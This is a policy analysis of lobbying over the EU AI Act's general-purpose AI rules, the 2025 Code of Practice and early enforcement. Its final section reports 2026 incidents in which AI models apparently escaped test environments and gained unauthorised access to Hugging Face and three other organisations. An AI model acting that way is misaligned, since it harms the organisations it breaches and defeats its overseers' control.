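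Text analysis can also compare many submissions at once. Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, a master's thesis at Lund University, used it to study how interest groups influenced the Act through the public consultation. The smaller coalition of civil society groups did better than Loehr had expected. Loehr avoided interviews because the people involved might bias the results. This was a reasonable precaution, since lobbyists like to take credit and officials like to seem independent. But similar language can mean that a group and the Commission already agreed. The thesis also covers an early stage, so it cannot explain duties that were added later.

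TFS has a stronger claim to credit for the structure of the rules than FLI has for the definition, since the law sorts models into tiers partly by training compute, as TFS proposed. But TFS published its blueprint only a few days before the Commission suggested tiers in early October 2023, which left officials very little time to draw on it. TFS's first recorded meeting on the Act that autumn came after the Commission's suggestion. TFS had been working on the plan for two years and may well have shared it with officials earlier, but the case for its influence depends on contacts that nobody has documented. Negotiators also had other examples of a compute threshold by the time they settled on a figure. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used a threshold ten times as high as the Act's to decide which American developers had to report to the government.

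The upper tier rests on the idea of systemic risk. According to his author biography, Uuk helped shape the provisions on it, but Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* describes the origins of the definition as unclear. CEPS (2024) noted with relief that the Act does not mention human extinction, a risk that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had alluded to in her State of the Union speech in September 2023. But Recital 110 lists many of the concerns of catastrophic-risk groups, including loss of control, help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Much of this list closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023, so the drafters probably took it from there. Groups such as FLI may have influenced the G7, but that would be a separate and more distant effect.

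### Keeping the duties in late 2023

Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on 10 November 2023, eight days before France, Germany and Italy completed their joint paper and more than two weeks before most of the open letters appeared. The public campaign therefore did not create Parliament's resistance, and Parliament had its own leverage because it could veto the Act.

The campaign could still have made it more embarrassing for the three governments to hold out, or reassured Parliament's negotiators that they had support. But if the governments accepted the duties in exchange for exceptions on policing, they may not have changed their minds about foundation models.

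TFS had access to the Commission at the right time, but during those weeks the Commission moved away from what TFS wanted, towards a non-binding code for the most capable models. TFS may have prevented something weaker, but the Commission's drafts give no sign of it.

Other campaigners wanted the duties for their own reasons. Campaigning by creators' organisations better explains the duty to summarise training content than campaigning by the catastrophic-risk groups does. Two of the four duties on every developer, the summary and the copyright policy, address issues that creators had campaigned on and that were not among FLI's or TFS's main demands. Small firms that build on other companies' models also had an interest in the duty requiring developers to give them information.

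Rights groups had called for duties on developers since at least 2022, and their supporters claim credit too. In an October 2023 report, the European AI & Society Fund credited civil society organisations with helping to establish important safeguards for fundamental rights, transparency and accountability. But in EDRi's *Packed with loopholes*, rights groups complained that they had little opportunity to contribute, particularly in the Council and in the final negotiations. If so, their influence on the general-purpose AI rules probably came mostly through Parliament.

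Researchers have examined how these groups argued more than what they achieved. Fenner's *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* analysed policy and campaign documents and found a split between established digital rights groups and newer organisations concerned with existential risk. It attributes the split to differences in institutions, organisation and funding. Because of the split, lawmakers heard different arguments for regulating the same companies, which makes it harder to say whose argument persuaded them.

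Writers in the effective altruism movement have disagreed about whether public campaigning or policy drafting mattered more. One commenter pointed to the open letters and newspaper articles of November 2023, and to public figures such as Tegmark and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, and worried that the movement was neglecting such work. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that it was far from clear that people who had developed the policies, or worked on them in Brussels, should have spent more time on publicity. The commenter admitted that it is difficult to know what any one campaign achieves.

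Drafting and publicity suited different stages. In early 2022 the Council had no draft duties that the public could defend, and someone had to write a workable proposal. By November 2023 detailed texts existed, and the main question was whether three governments would accept binding rules at all, which publicity could plausibly affect. But FLI also published replacement wording in 2023, and TFS published a whole regulatory scheme, so the two kinds of work overlapped.

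If FLI, TFS and ControlAI had stayed out of the dispute, Parliament would still have had its veto and the support of academics, creators, rights groups and small firms. The duties would probably have survived, though perhaps in a weaker form, because Parliament might have settled for less if it had felt more isolated.

### Setting the level of strictness

In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had "largely succeeded in preventing much-needed requirements" for foundation models. It wrote this at the worst moment of the negotiations and acknowledged that the issue was still under discussion. Negotiators agreed on binding duties a few weeks later, so the conclusion is too pessimistic as a description of the final law.

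It holds up better on compulsory outside testing and the high-risk label. The companies had opposed both, and the final law imposes neither on general-purpose models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, a summary of Time's investigation, says OpenAI "successfully argued" against the label.

Claims about industry's influence need the same tests as claims about FLI's. Parliament dropped the high-risk label in the months after lobbying meetings peaked in March 2023. The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had asked for "flexibility" and that Microsoft's ethics staff had pushed for voluntary commitments. This is fairly good evidence that Parliament changed its position after contact with industry. But Voss had his own objection, that the label "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", and Parliament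 replaced the label with binding duties, which is not what Microsoft wanted. Industry very probably contributed to the decision to drop the label without determining the result.

European start-ups may have won more concessions than the large American companies did. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, uses drafts, company papers, lobbying records and press reports to trace the negotiations from June 2022 to December 2023, and compares the order of events with what several explanations would predict. In Wang's account, lawmakers resisted the large American companies until June 2023 and then made concessions to European firms such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Wang thinks these firms succeeded because they had better access to their own governments, seemed more credible, and shared the EU's wish for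 technological independence.

This fits the events of November 2023 well, but Wang exaggerates both halves of the account. Before June 2023, the Council had already postponed most of the duties, which Schyns attributes to lobbying, and Parliament had dropped the high-risk label. Wang writes that the final deal merely encourages most developers to regulate themselves, but it imposes legal duties on all of them. The study begins in June 2022, just after the French draft, so it cannot show how those duties got into the text.

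An earlier study helps explain why national industries mattered. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation from companies, campaign groups, research institutes and others in the EU. All types of organisation were concerned about AI and supported some regulation, but businesses were less worried and preferred laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The study did not measure whether organisations got what they wanted, and it predates the dispute over general-purpose AI. Even so, the pattern fits the pressure on France and Germany, each of which had a promising developer to protect. No government had a comparable stake in FLI's proposals.

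## What do critics say about the donors and the focus on catastrophic risk?

Critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from harm that AI already does, that strict rules protect the largest companies from competition, and that a few rich donors, many of them foreign, should not influence European law. In March 2026 Vitalik Buterin, the largest donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), said that big political campaigns on AI can backfire. The objection about donors is the hardest to answer, because the people behind more than half of The Future Society's (TFS's) 2023 budget remain unidentified. The objection that strict rules protect large companies applies more to what FLI asked for than to the law the EU passed.

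### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the focus on existential risk was useful to large technology companies. It said the subject gave them access to politicians, let them look virtuous by making voluntary promises about the distant future, and drew attention away from current harm. As examples of such harm, it cited the Netherlands, Britain and Australia, where biased algorithms had led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people.

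The companies had access to policymakers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met the commissioner Thierry Breton to announce a voluntary "AI Pact" for the period before the Act applied. Sam Altman of OpenAI toured European capitals and said his company would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he later withdrew. But Corporate Europe Observatory does not show that warnings of extinction got them these meetings, and most politicians would have wanted to meet Altman anyway after ChatGPT's success.

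Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, makes a stronger version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He compares AI executives with the tobacco companies, which avoided regulation by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future disasters to make present problems look small and to present themselves as the only people who can control the technology. His best evidence is a September 2023 speech by Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. She repeated the wording of a letter on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had published in May, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

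The speech shows that a politician could take extinction seriously and still like self-regulation. It is weaker evidence that executives had a strategy, and Kayser-Bril only guesses at their motives. He also counts the March 2023 call for a pause in AI development as part of the strategy, because executives such as Elon Musk signed it and then kept developing AI. But FLI, which published the letter, had been asking for binding duties on developers since before ChatGPT existed.

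*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the think tank CEPS, accused longtermists of wanting "the opposite of an AI Act", saying they would rather discuss extinction than regulate AI in hiring or healthcare. This describes FLI poorly, since it proposed legal text throughout the negotiations. CEPS also concluded that the alarm had not swayed EU regulators, whereas Kayser-Bril thinks the executives' trick worked.

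This criticism stems from a disagreement about how to compare present and future harm. Economists usually discount the future. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, €100 of damage a century from now counts as about €5 today. Longtermists, according to CEPS, set the rate at zero, so the damage counts in full. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, the AlgorithmWatch position paper (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), rejects the conclusion that, if extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives, a 1 per cent chance of it counts as a loss of one billion lives, more than almost any present injustice could match. It argues that the 1 per cent is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, unlike the measured odds of a coin toss, and that benefits elsewhere do not offset a violation of someone's rights.

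These critics also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers that are hard to model. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone. The critics call this route to collapse about as plausible as an AI escaping control. They concede that their suspicion of bias needs empirical research.

FLI's published case for the duties relied mostly on bias, security flaws and the cost to small firms, and did not depend on this arithmetic. When Politico asked about FLI's priorities in 2022, Mark Brakel, FLI's European policy director, cited plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm that maximised engagement. "These are AI safety failures today," he said, according to NEWS.am. Loi and colleagues hold that genuine dialogue is impossible while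 longtermist methods dominate. However, FLI had signed joint letters with rights groups in 2022 and 2023, the second of which put fundamental rights assessments first.

Rights groups wanted more regulation of general-purpose models. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained that Parliament's 2023 text covered them only "to a limited extent" compared with its earlier work on general-purpose systems. Microsoft and Google wanted less regulation. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not […] the technology", and that September Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. If talk of catastrophe was meant to spare the companies regulation, it worked badly, because the people most worried about catastrophe supported rules that the companies opposed.

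Changes to the high-risk rules in the same months are a better argument that the focus on catastrophic risk was a distraction. Parliament had let companies declare that a system in a listed area posed no significant harm. The Commission then suggested three conditions for exempting a system from the high-risk category, and companies would judge for themselves whether they met them. The firm behind the recruitment tool could therefore have tried to argue that the strict rules didn't apply to it. Parliament's legal service criticised the plan, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that negotiators agreed to it in principle in late October 2023, while the argument over foundation models was growing.

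More than a hundred civil society organisations protested against the change, so the debate about foundation models had not made them overlook it. Companies such as Uber and Spotify had also complained about the high-risk categories, which explains the outcome at least as well. Bargaining may instead have weakened the protection of rights. Governments may have accepted duties on model developers in exchange for exceptions on policing. If they did, saving those duties made it harder to protect people from police surveillance, and the two camps' priorities conflicted even though both wanted the duties.

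### Do strict rules protect the largest companies?

Cédric O, the former French minister who advised Mistral AI, wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. The trade association DigitalEurope warned that limits on foundation models could hurt newcomers, and noted that only 3 per cent of the world's AI "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars) came from the EU, according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* reports the criticism that FLI's proposed limits on open-source models would lock in the technology giants' advantages.

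Fixed compliance costs do burden small firms most, and Google's and Microsoft's opposition does not refute the argument, because a rule can reduce a large company's profits and still help it against smaller rivals. But the 3 per cent figure is for Europe before the Act applied to anyone. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute attributed the concentration in generative AI to older monopolies over data and computing power, which would have persisted without any rules on models.

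The final law's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP protects most small developers. By the usual formula, a developer could train a 7-billion-parameter model, roughly the size of Mistral 7B, on about 240 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. That is about fifteen times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1. If the developer publishes the model under a suitable licence, the open-source exemption reduces its duties further.

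A challenger loses this protection if it catches up. Mistral Large was among the models estimated to be over the threshold in August 2024, fifteen months after Mistral was founded. That undermines O's prediction, although he was criticizing Parliament's stricter draft, and shows that the upper tier can include a young European company as well as Google.

Open models above the threshold get no exemption, and their developers cannot recall published copies after discovering a risk. The law does not ban publishing a very capable open model, but it gives the developer good reason to hesitate.

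FLI's demands for outside certification and customer checks, including for open-source models, would have gone much further. A volunteer project could hardly have paid for the audits or tracked who downloaded its model. Without exceptions, these rules would probably have stopped much open publication of general-purpose models, while large companies that sell access online could have met them more easily. The critics are right about this part of FLI's programme, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

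On the duties that did pass, defenders such as ControlAI could reply that exempting general-purpose models would have moved the burden to small firms that build on them. Rules like those Parliament proposed would also have burdened the established developers. A Stanford study that Corporate Europe Observatory cites found that these developers largely failed to meet Parliament's proposed requirements, and scored especially badly on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

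### Should a few rich donors influence European law?

Loi and colleagues argue that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions, and they name FLI and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as influential organisations. Most of their examples are not European. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, which is not lobbying, and a fellow it placed in the office of a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. They remark that EU lobbying rules would typically require more transparency than that arrangement provided.

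The stronger European evidence comes from the groups' own accounts, which show that FLI relies on a foundation linked to its own leaders and that TFS relies on money outsiders cannot trace to a person. Even with disclosure under the EU's rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the people behind TFS's money have an interest in an AI company.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) refuses money from AI companies, naming Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples, and says donors do not set its positions, apart from Jaan Tallinn's vote as a director. The refusal prevents a company from buying FLI's support directly, but the policy as worded does not cover individuals who own shares in those companies. Musk was an early donor, and Politico suggested in 2022 that his turmoil at Twitter might make lawmakers nervous about talking to the group.

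Rights groups depend on wealthy donors too. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) describes a survey of the fund's grantees. The fund pools money from private foundations, and two-thirds of the grantees also received money directly from at least one of those foundations. They relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core costs such as salaries. Many would have had to cut or end their work on AI without further grants. The fund kept the answers confidential because groups feared that talking openly about funding would hurt their chances of getting more.

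Some of this money also comes from American technology fortunes. Luminate belongs to the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. In a later announcement from the European AI & Society Fund, *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, representatives of another Omidyar initiative and of the Hewlett Foundation explain why they take part. A co-founder of Hewlett-Packard set up the Hewlett Foundation.

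So the objection cannot apply to FLI alone. The rights groups' funding is less concentrated, however, since those in the survey named 41 philanthropic funders between them, and only one group reported accepting corporate donations. But groups that need a new grant every few years have more reason to please their donors than FLI, which has an endowment. Several rights groups told the fund they were worried about strategic reviews under way at the foundations that support them.

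Anyone who thinks private wealth should have no part in lawmaking has grounds to object to both camps and to the companies that outspent them. For those who accept advocacy but want to know who pays for it, TFS's untraceable contributions give the most reason to object.

### Buterin's criticism of FLI

On 13 March 2026 Buterin posted a statement on X about his relationship with FLI. He wrote that in 2021 the group had shown him a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, and work to promote peace and help people establish the truth. He said it had since turned to cultural and political action, and he did not want people to take his gift as agreement with that. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* quotes his main worry, that large political campaigns with "big money pools" can cause backlashes and produce solutions that are "both authoritarian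 and fragile".

Buterin used biosafety as his example, writing that FLI's main approach was to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. He considered this fragile because people can get around the safeguards, for instance by training a model further. In the passages that Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* reproduces, he feared that supporters of this approach would next want to ban open-source AI, and then help one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world.

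According to Buterin, FLI defended the change by saying that conditions were different from 2021 and that it had to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. His post also supports FLI's statement that he has no role in its decisions, because FLI evidently pursued a strategy that its largest donor disliked.

FLI's spending partly supports his description. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, which was about 30 per cent of its spending excluding grants and more than it spent on staff. Its work on the AI Act fits less well. FLI was commenting on the EU's plans before Buterin's gift, so lobbying in Europe was not a later departure from the plan he describes. Its small team there also spent much of its time on legal drafting. The quoted passages do not mention the EU or the Act.

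When France, Germany and Italy turned against the duties in November 2023, they were worried about Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and they objected to Parliament's text and the proposed tiers, not to a campaign by FLI. Buterin's warning about backlash is therefore less relevant here than his concern about open models, given the audits that FLI wanted in 2023. Buterin prefers to pay for defensive technology, and has recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and systems. But he did not break with FLI altogether, and in the same post he praised a declaration it supports on keeping humans in charge of AI, which warns against concentrating power in a few hands.

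## Did the groups keep their influence once the rules were put into practice?

The catastrophic-risk groups kept much of their influence after the Act passed, though more through experts than through lobbying. The Code of Practice of July 2025 commits the companies that sign it to let independent outsiders test their most capable models, a requirement that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had failed to get into the Act. Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society (TFS), is vice-chair of the scientific panel that advises the Commission on enforcement. Rights groups did worse, as the Code's drafters in March 2025 made it optional for companies to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, which Google and Microsoft had asked for.

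### Why the argument moved to a code

The Act left open the choice of tests and the acceptable level of risk, so whoever wrote the Code would decide much of what the duties meant in practice. Companies do not have to sign the Code, but those that do get a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

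The AI Office opened the drafting of the code of practice on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission led the groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

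Some of the thirteen had long worried about the same dangers as FLI and TFS. Yoshua Bengio, who had opposed exempting foundation models in 2023, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the governance group, whose part of the Code included outside assessment. Rishi Bommasani, who led the Stanford paper that introduced the term "foundation model", was a vice-chair of the transparency group. They served as individual experts, not lobbyists. But Bengio already believed that advanced AI might be dangerous, and this probably helped the catastrophic-risk groups more than any position paper could.

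### Outside assessment, draft by draft

In the 30 June 2025 version of its entry in Germany's public lobby register, FLI makes a single demand about the Code, that it should require testing by qualified and independent third parties (Future of Life Institute, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes*, 2025).

The first draft already contained a version of this, under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk, for example by the AI Office or other outside evaluators. The drafters had not settled the details, and they asked readers when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive and who would count as a suitable evaluator in such a young industry.

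The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, summarises conflicting feedback on outside assessment of models. Developers objected that there were still few evaluators, that the work might be onerous and unnecessary, and that the clause could turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime". Others insisted on mandatory testing before release. The draft would require outside assessors for a particular risk only if a developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself.

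Suppose a company finishes a model that is far better at breaking into computer networks than anything on the market. The company would struggle to show that the model adds no risk, so it would have to have outsiders assess that ability. A slightly improved version of a model already on the market probably wouldn't need an outside assessor. If the company searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could assess the model itself and explain why in its report to the AI Office.

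The drafters also tried to ease developers' fear of a licensing system. A developer would submit the outsiders' findings only when it released the model, and it could reject their recommendations if it recorded the disagreement. FLI had proposed a licensing system in July 2023, under which no AI system could be sold without an auditor's certificate.

The same draft brought back weaker forms of two other requests that lawmakers had refused FLI. Developers of closed models would give outside researchers access after release and promise not to retaliate against those who acted in good faith. The drafters suggested a target of 30 days for granting access requests. They also encouraged these developers to monitor use through logs.

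The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the requirement for outside assessment before release but exempted models that were sufficiently safe. *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, notes that some people later discussed dropping the requirement, but it survived. The final wording is in an appendix to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

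| Version | Outside assessment before release | When a developer can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Left open |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Assessment of particular risks by qualified outsiders | It can show that the model adds no risk and has the expertise to assess it, or it finds no qualified assessor |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Assessment by independent outsiders, including tests of the model | The model is sufficiently safe |
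| Final Code, July 2025 | Tests by qualified independent outsiders, in addition to the developer's own | The model is as safe as a comparable model or safer, or the developer finds no qualified evaluator |

FLI therefore got most of what it asked for in the German register, but much less than it had asked for in 2023. The requirement binds only companies that sign, and the evaluators cannot stop a release. The exemption for developers that cannot find an evaluator may also matter a good deal, because Google was probably right in 2023 that qualified testers were scarce.

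FLI's role in this is harder to establish. The requirement was in the first draft, before companies and campaigners had a text to argue over. The drafters wrote that they had drawn on nearly 430 submissions, the G7 code of conduct and the safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to governments, so FLI was one voice among many. Recital 114 of the Act also mentions outside testing, though only as an option. FLI and its allies more plausibly helped keep the requirement in 2025, when companies were pressing for a lighter text, but the deciding discussions were private.

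### Who signed

The European Commission lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, IBM and Cohere among the signatories of the general-purpose AI code of practice. Amazon and Anthropic signed too. Mistral signed less than two years after its adviser Cédric O warned that the Act could kill the company.

Meta refused to sign the Code, having called an earlier draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. xAI's choice suggests outside testing was not the hardest part of the Code for every developer to accept.

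Industry as a whole was not satisfied with the Code. On the day it came out, the trade association CCIA Europe said it still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

### Who had access to the drafters

In April 2025, between the third draft and the final Code, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, a study of the drafting. The researchers interviewed participants and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. They concluded that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the text.

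Google had complained to the Commission in January that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. The developers were outnumbered, since the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations and only a few dozen of them developed models. But the developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. The invited companies included fifteen from America, nearly half of the total, and European ones such as Mistral. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and according to the study's sources they never received the minutes the organisers had promised.

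These organisations took part in large online meetings. They had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During a meeting they could react with emojis but could not speak or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

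The study also examined the three consultants that helped the AI Office run the process, Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS. They organised meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised participants' written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had won a Microsoft award as a business partner, and Accenture, which works with most of the large American developers, had bought Intellera. CEPS's corporate members, which paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the researchers consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

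The Commission did not answer the two watchdogs before they published. In June the watchdogs were preparing a complaint to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). When the Commission released the Code, it stressed the independence of the thirteen experts and the contributions of more than 1,000 stakeholders, including civil society and AI safety experts (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

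The evidence on access is good, because the separate workshops were an official part of the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain took a milder view of them, saying the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the Commission included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave the developers direct access. The evidence on results is more mixed. The study appeared more than two months before the final Code, so it could not consider the outside testing that survived. Many of its sources were anonymous participants who had lost arguments, and its two authors campaign against corporate lobbying.

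Complaints about access continued until the end of drafting. In June 2025 Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of TFS wrote *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, which accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage. Members of Parliament asked why most developers had reportedly seen the final draft when Parliament had not. FLI's Risto Uuk had told the watchdogs in April that the Commission was trying to help business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". He also pointed to pressure from the Trump administration, whose mission to the EU had sent a letter opposing the Code, as Euronews (2025) reported.

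### Why discrimination became optional

The list of risks that every signatory must assess matters as much as the tests, because signatories have to consider other risks only under certain conditions. The first draft listed six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, the use of AI to speed up AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

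Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make assessing the risk of discrimination optional. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as proof that the companies coordinated, which they may have done, but both may have copied a trade association's text. The third draft moved "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to a second list of risks, which developers need only consider if they are reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Eight current and former members of Parliament told Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen of their "great concern". The final Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

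This is the best evidence so far for the argument that a focus on catastrophe pushes present harm aside. The change removed the risk that rights groups cared about most and left largely those that mattered most to FLI and TFS. But the documents show Google and Microsoft, not FLI or TFS, asking for the change. The companies had a practical reason, since a test for bias would apply to nearly everything a model does, whereas few models can help anyone build a weapon. They also had a legal argument, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and small models also produce discriminatory results.

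In the recruitment example, the language model's developer can sign the Code, decide that bias is not specific to its model's most advanced capabilities, and never test whether the model ranks women below men. The software firm still has to check its tool for bias under the high-risk rules. FLI and the rights groups jointly argued in 2022 that such faults should be corrected at the source.

The drafters also softened the copyright chapter. The second draft committed signatories to "due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, but the third committed them only to "reasonable efforts" to get information about those datasets. A participant who worked on AI governance told the watchdogs that companies had resisted outside evaluation too, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". If so, outside evaluation may have survived partly because the companies focused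 on copyright.

### Who works at the AI Office, and who advises it?

In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported in MLex, a regulatory news service, that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism (EA) and that the movement's concern with catastrophe was gaining influence there. He suggested that this could affect how the Commission regulates AI companies.

The first half of the claim is plausible. EA donors have paid for a large share of research on catastrophic risk from AI, so an office hiring people to test models for dangerous abilities will find many candidates who once held an EA-funded grant or fellowship. But "links" can mean anything from a student reading group to a career at an EA organisation. The Commission does not publish such details about its ordinary officials, so outsiders cannot check how many of them have links of either kind.

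Influence over the unit's work is harder to establish, because the unit would have much the same job whoever staffed it. The Act instructs the Commission to supervise systemic risks, and its recitals name loss of control and biological weapons, so even an official with no interest in EA would have to work on them. Better evidence of influence would be the unit pursuing a speculative danger while neglecting a present one that the law also covers. The Commission's first requests to developers, in August 2026, do not fit that description, because they covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described an avalanche of questions on copyright.

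The Commission's outside advisers are easier to study because their names are public. On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced a Scientific Panel of 60 experts on general-purpose AI and a separate Advisory Forum with a broader remit (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose academics had commented on the draft Act in 2021. Four of the thirteen people who drafted the Code, including Bengio and Anderljung, are also on the panel.

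The panel can send the AI Office an alert about a model by a simple majority, which lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model or place it in the upper tier. A third of the members can authorise a request for information from a developer. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains both procedures. TFS had to ask commissioners' offices for video calls in 2023, but its former negotiator for stricter rules now helps lead the panel, whose alerts the Commission has to consider.

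This does not mean that the catastrophic-risk groups control the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, most work in universities, no country has more than three members, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The panel also includes specialists in law, ethics and disinformation. Members' professional interests deserve as much attention as their links to EA. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies. Organisations like it stand to gain work from a rule that requires outside testing.

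### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

By 2025 the Commission was trying to cut regulation and had already dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. The package would delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 until as late as December 2027.

The Commission did not propose to delay the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, or its own power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. It also proposed to enlarge the AI Office's role by letting it supervise AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The rules that FLI and TFS had fought for thus fared better in the deregulation than the rules that mattered most to rights groups. One reason may be that the model rules affect a few large developers,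 most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses. In the recruitment example, only the software firm would have had duties under the 2021 proposal, but with the delay to the high-risk rules, the developer of the language model would have them more than a year before the firm did.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Eight days later, the evaluation rules it had adopted in July came into force, along with procedures for developers to defend themselves before being fined (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The Commission sent its first requests for information in August. Virkkunen later said they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin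 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

By then officials were asking companies to account for outside evaluation, and the AI Office was working out who should qualify as an evaluator. On 15 July experts from 19 organisations discussed the office's plan to score evaluators on their skill and their independence from the developer's management and money. The European Commission's report on the meeting, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, describes outside evaluators as "a key element" of assessing systemic risk. It cites Article 55 of the Act as well as the Code, although Article 55 does not mention outsiders. If the Commission holds to this reading, it could expect outside testing even from a developer like Meta that never signed the Code, and the developer could challenge that in court.

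The Commission faced its first hard cases after two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself.

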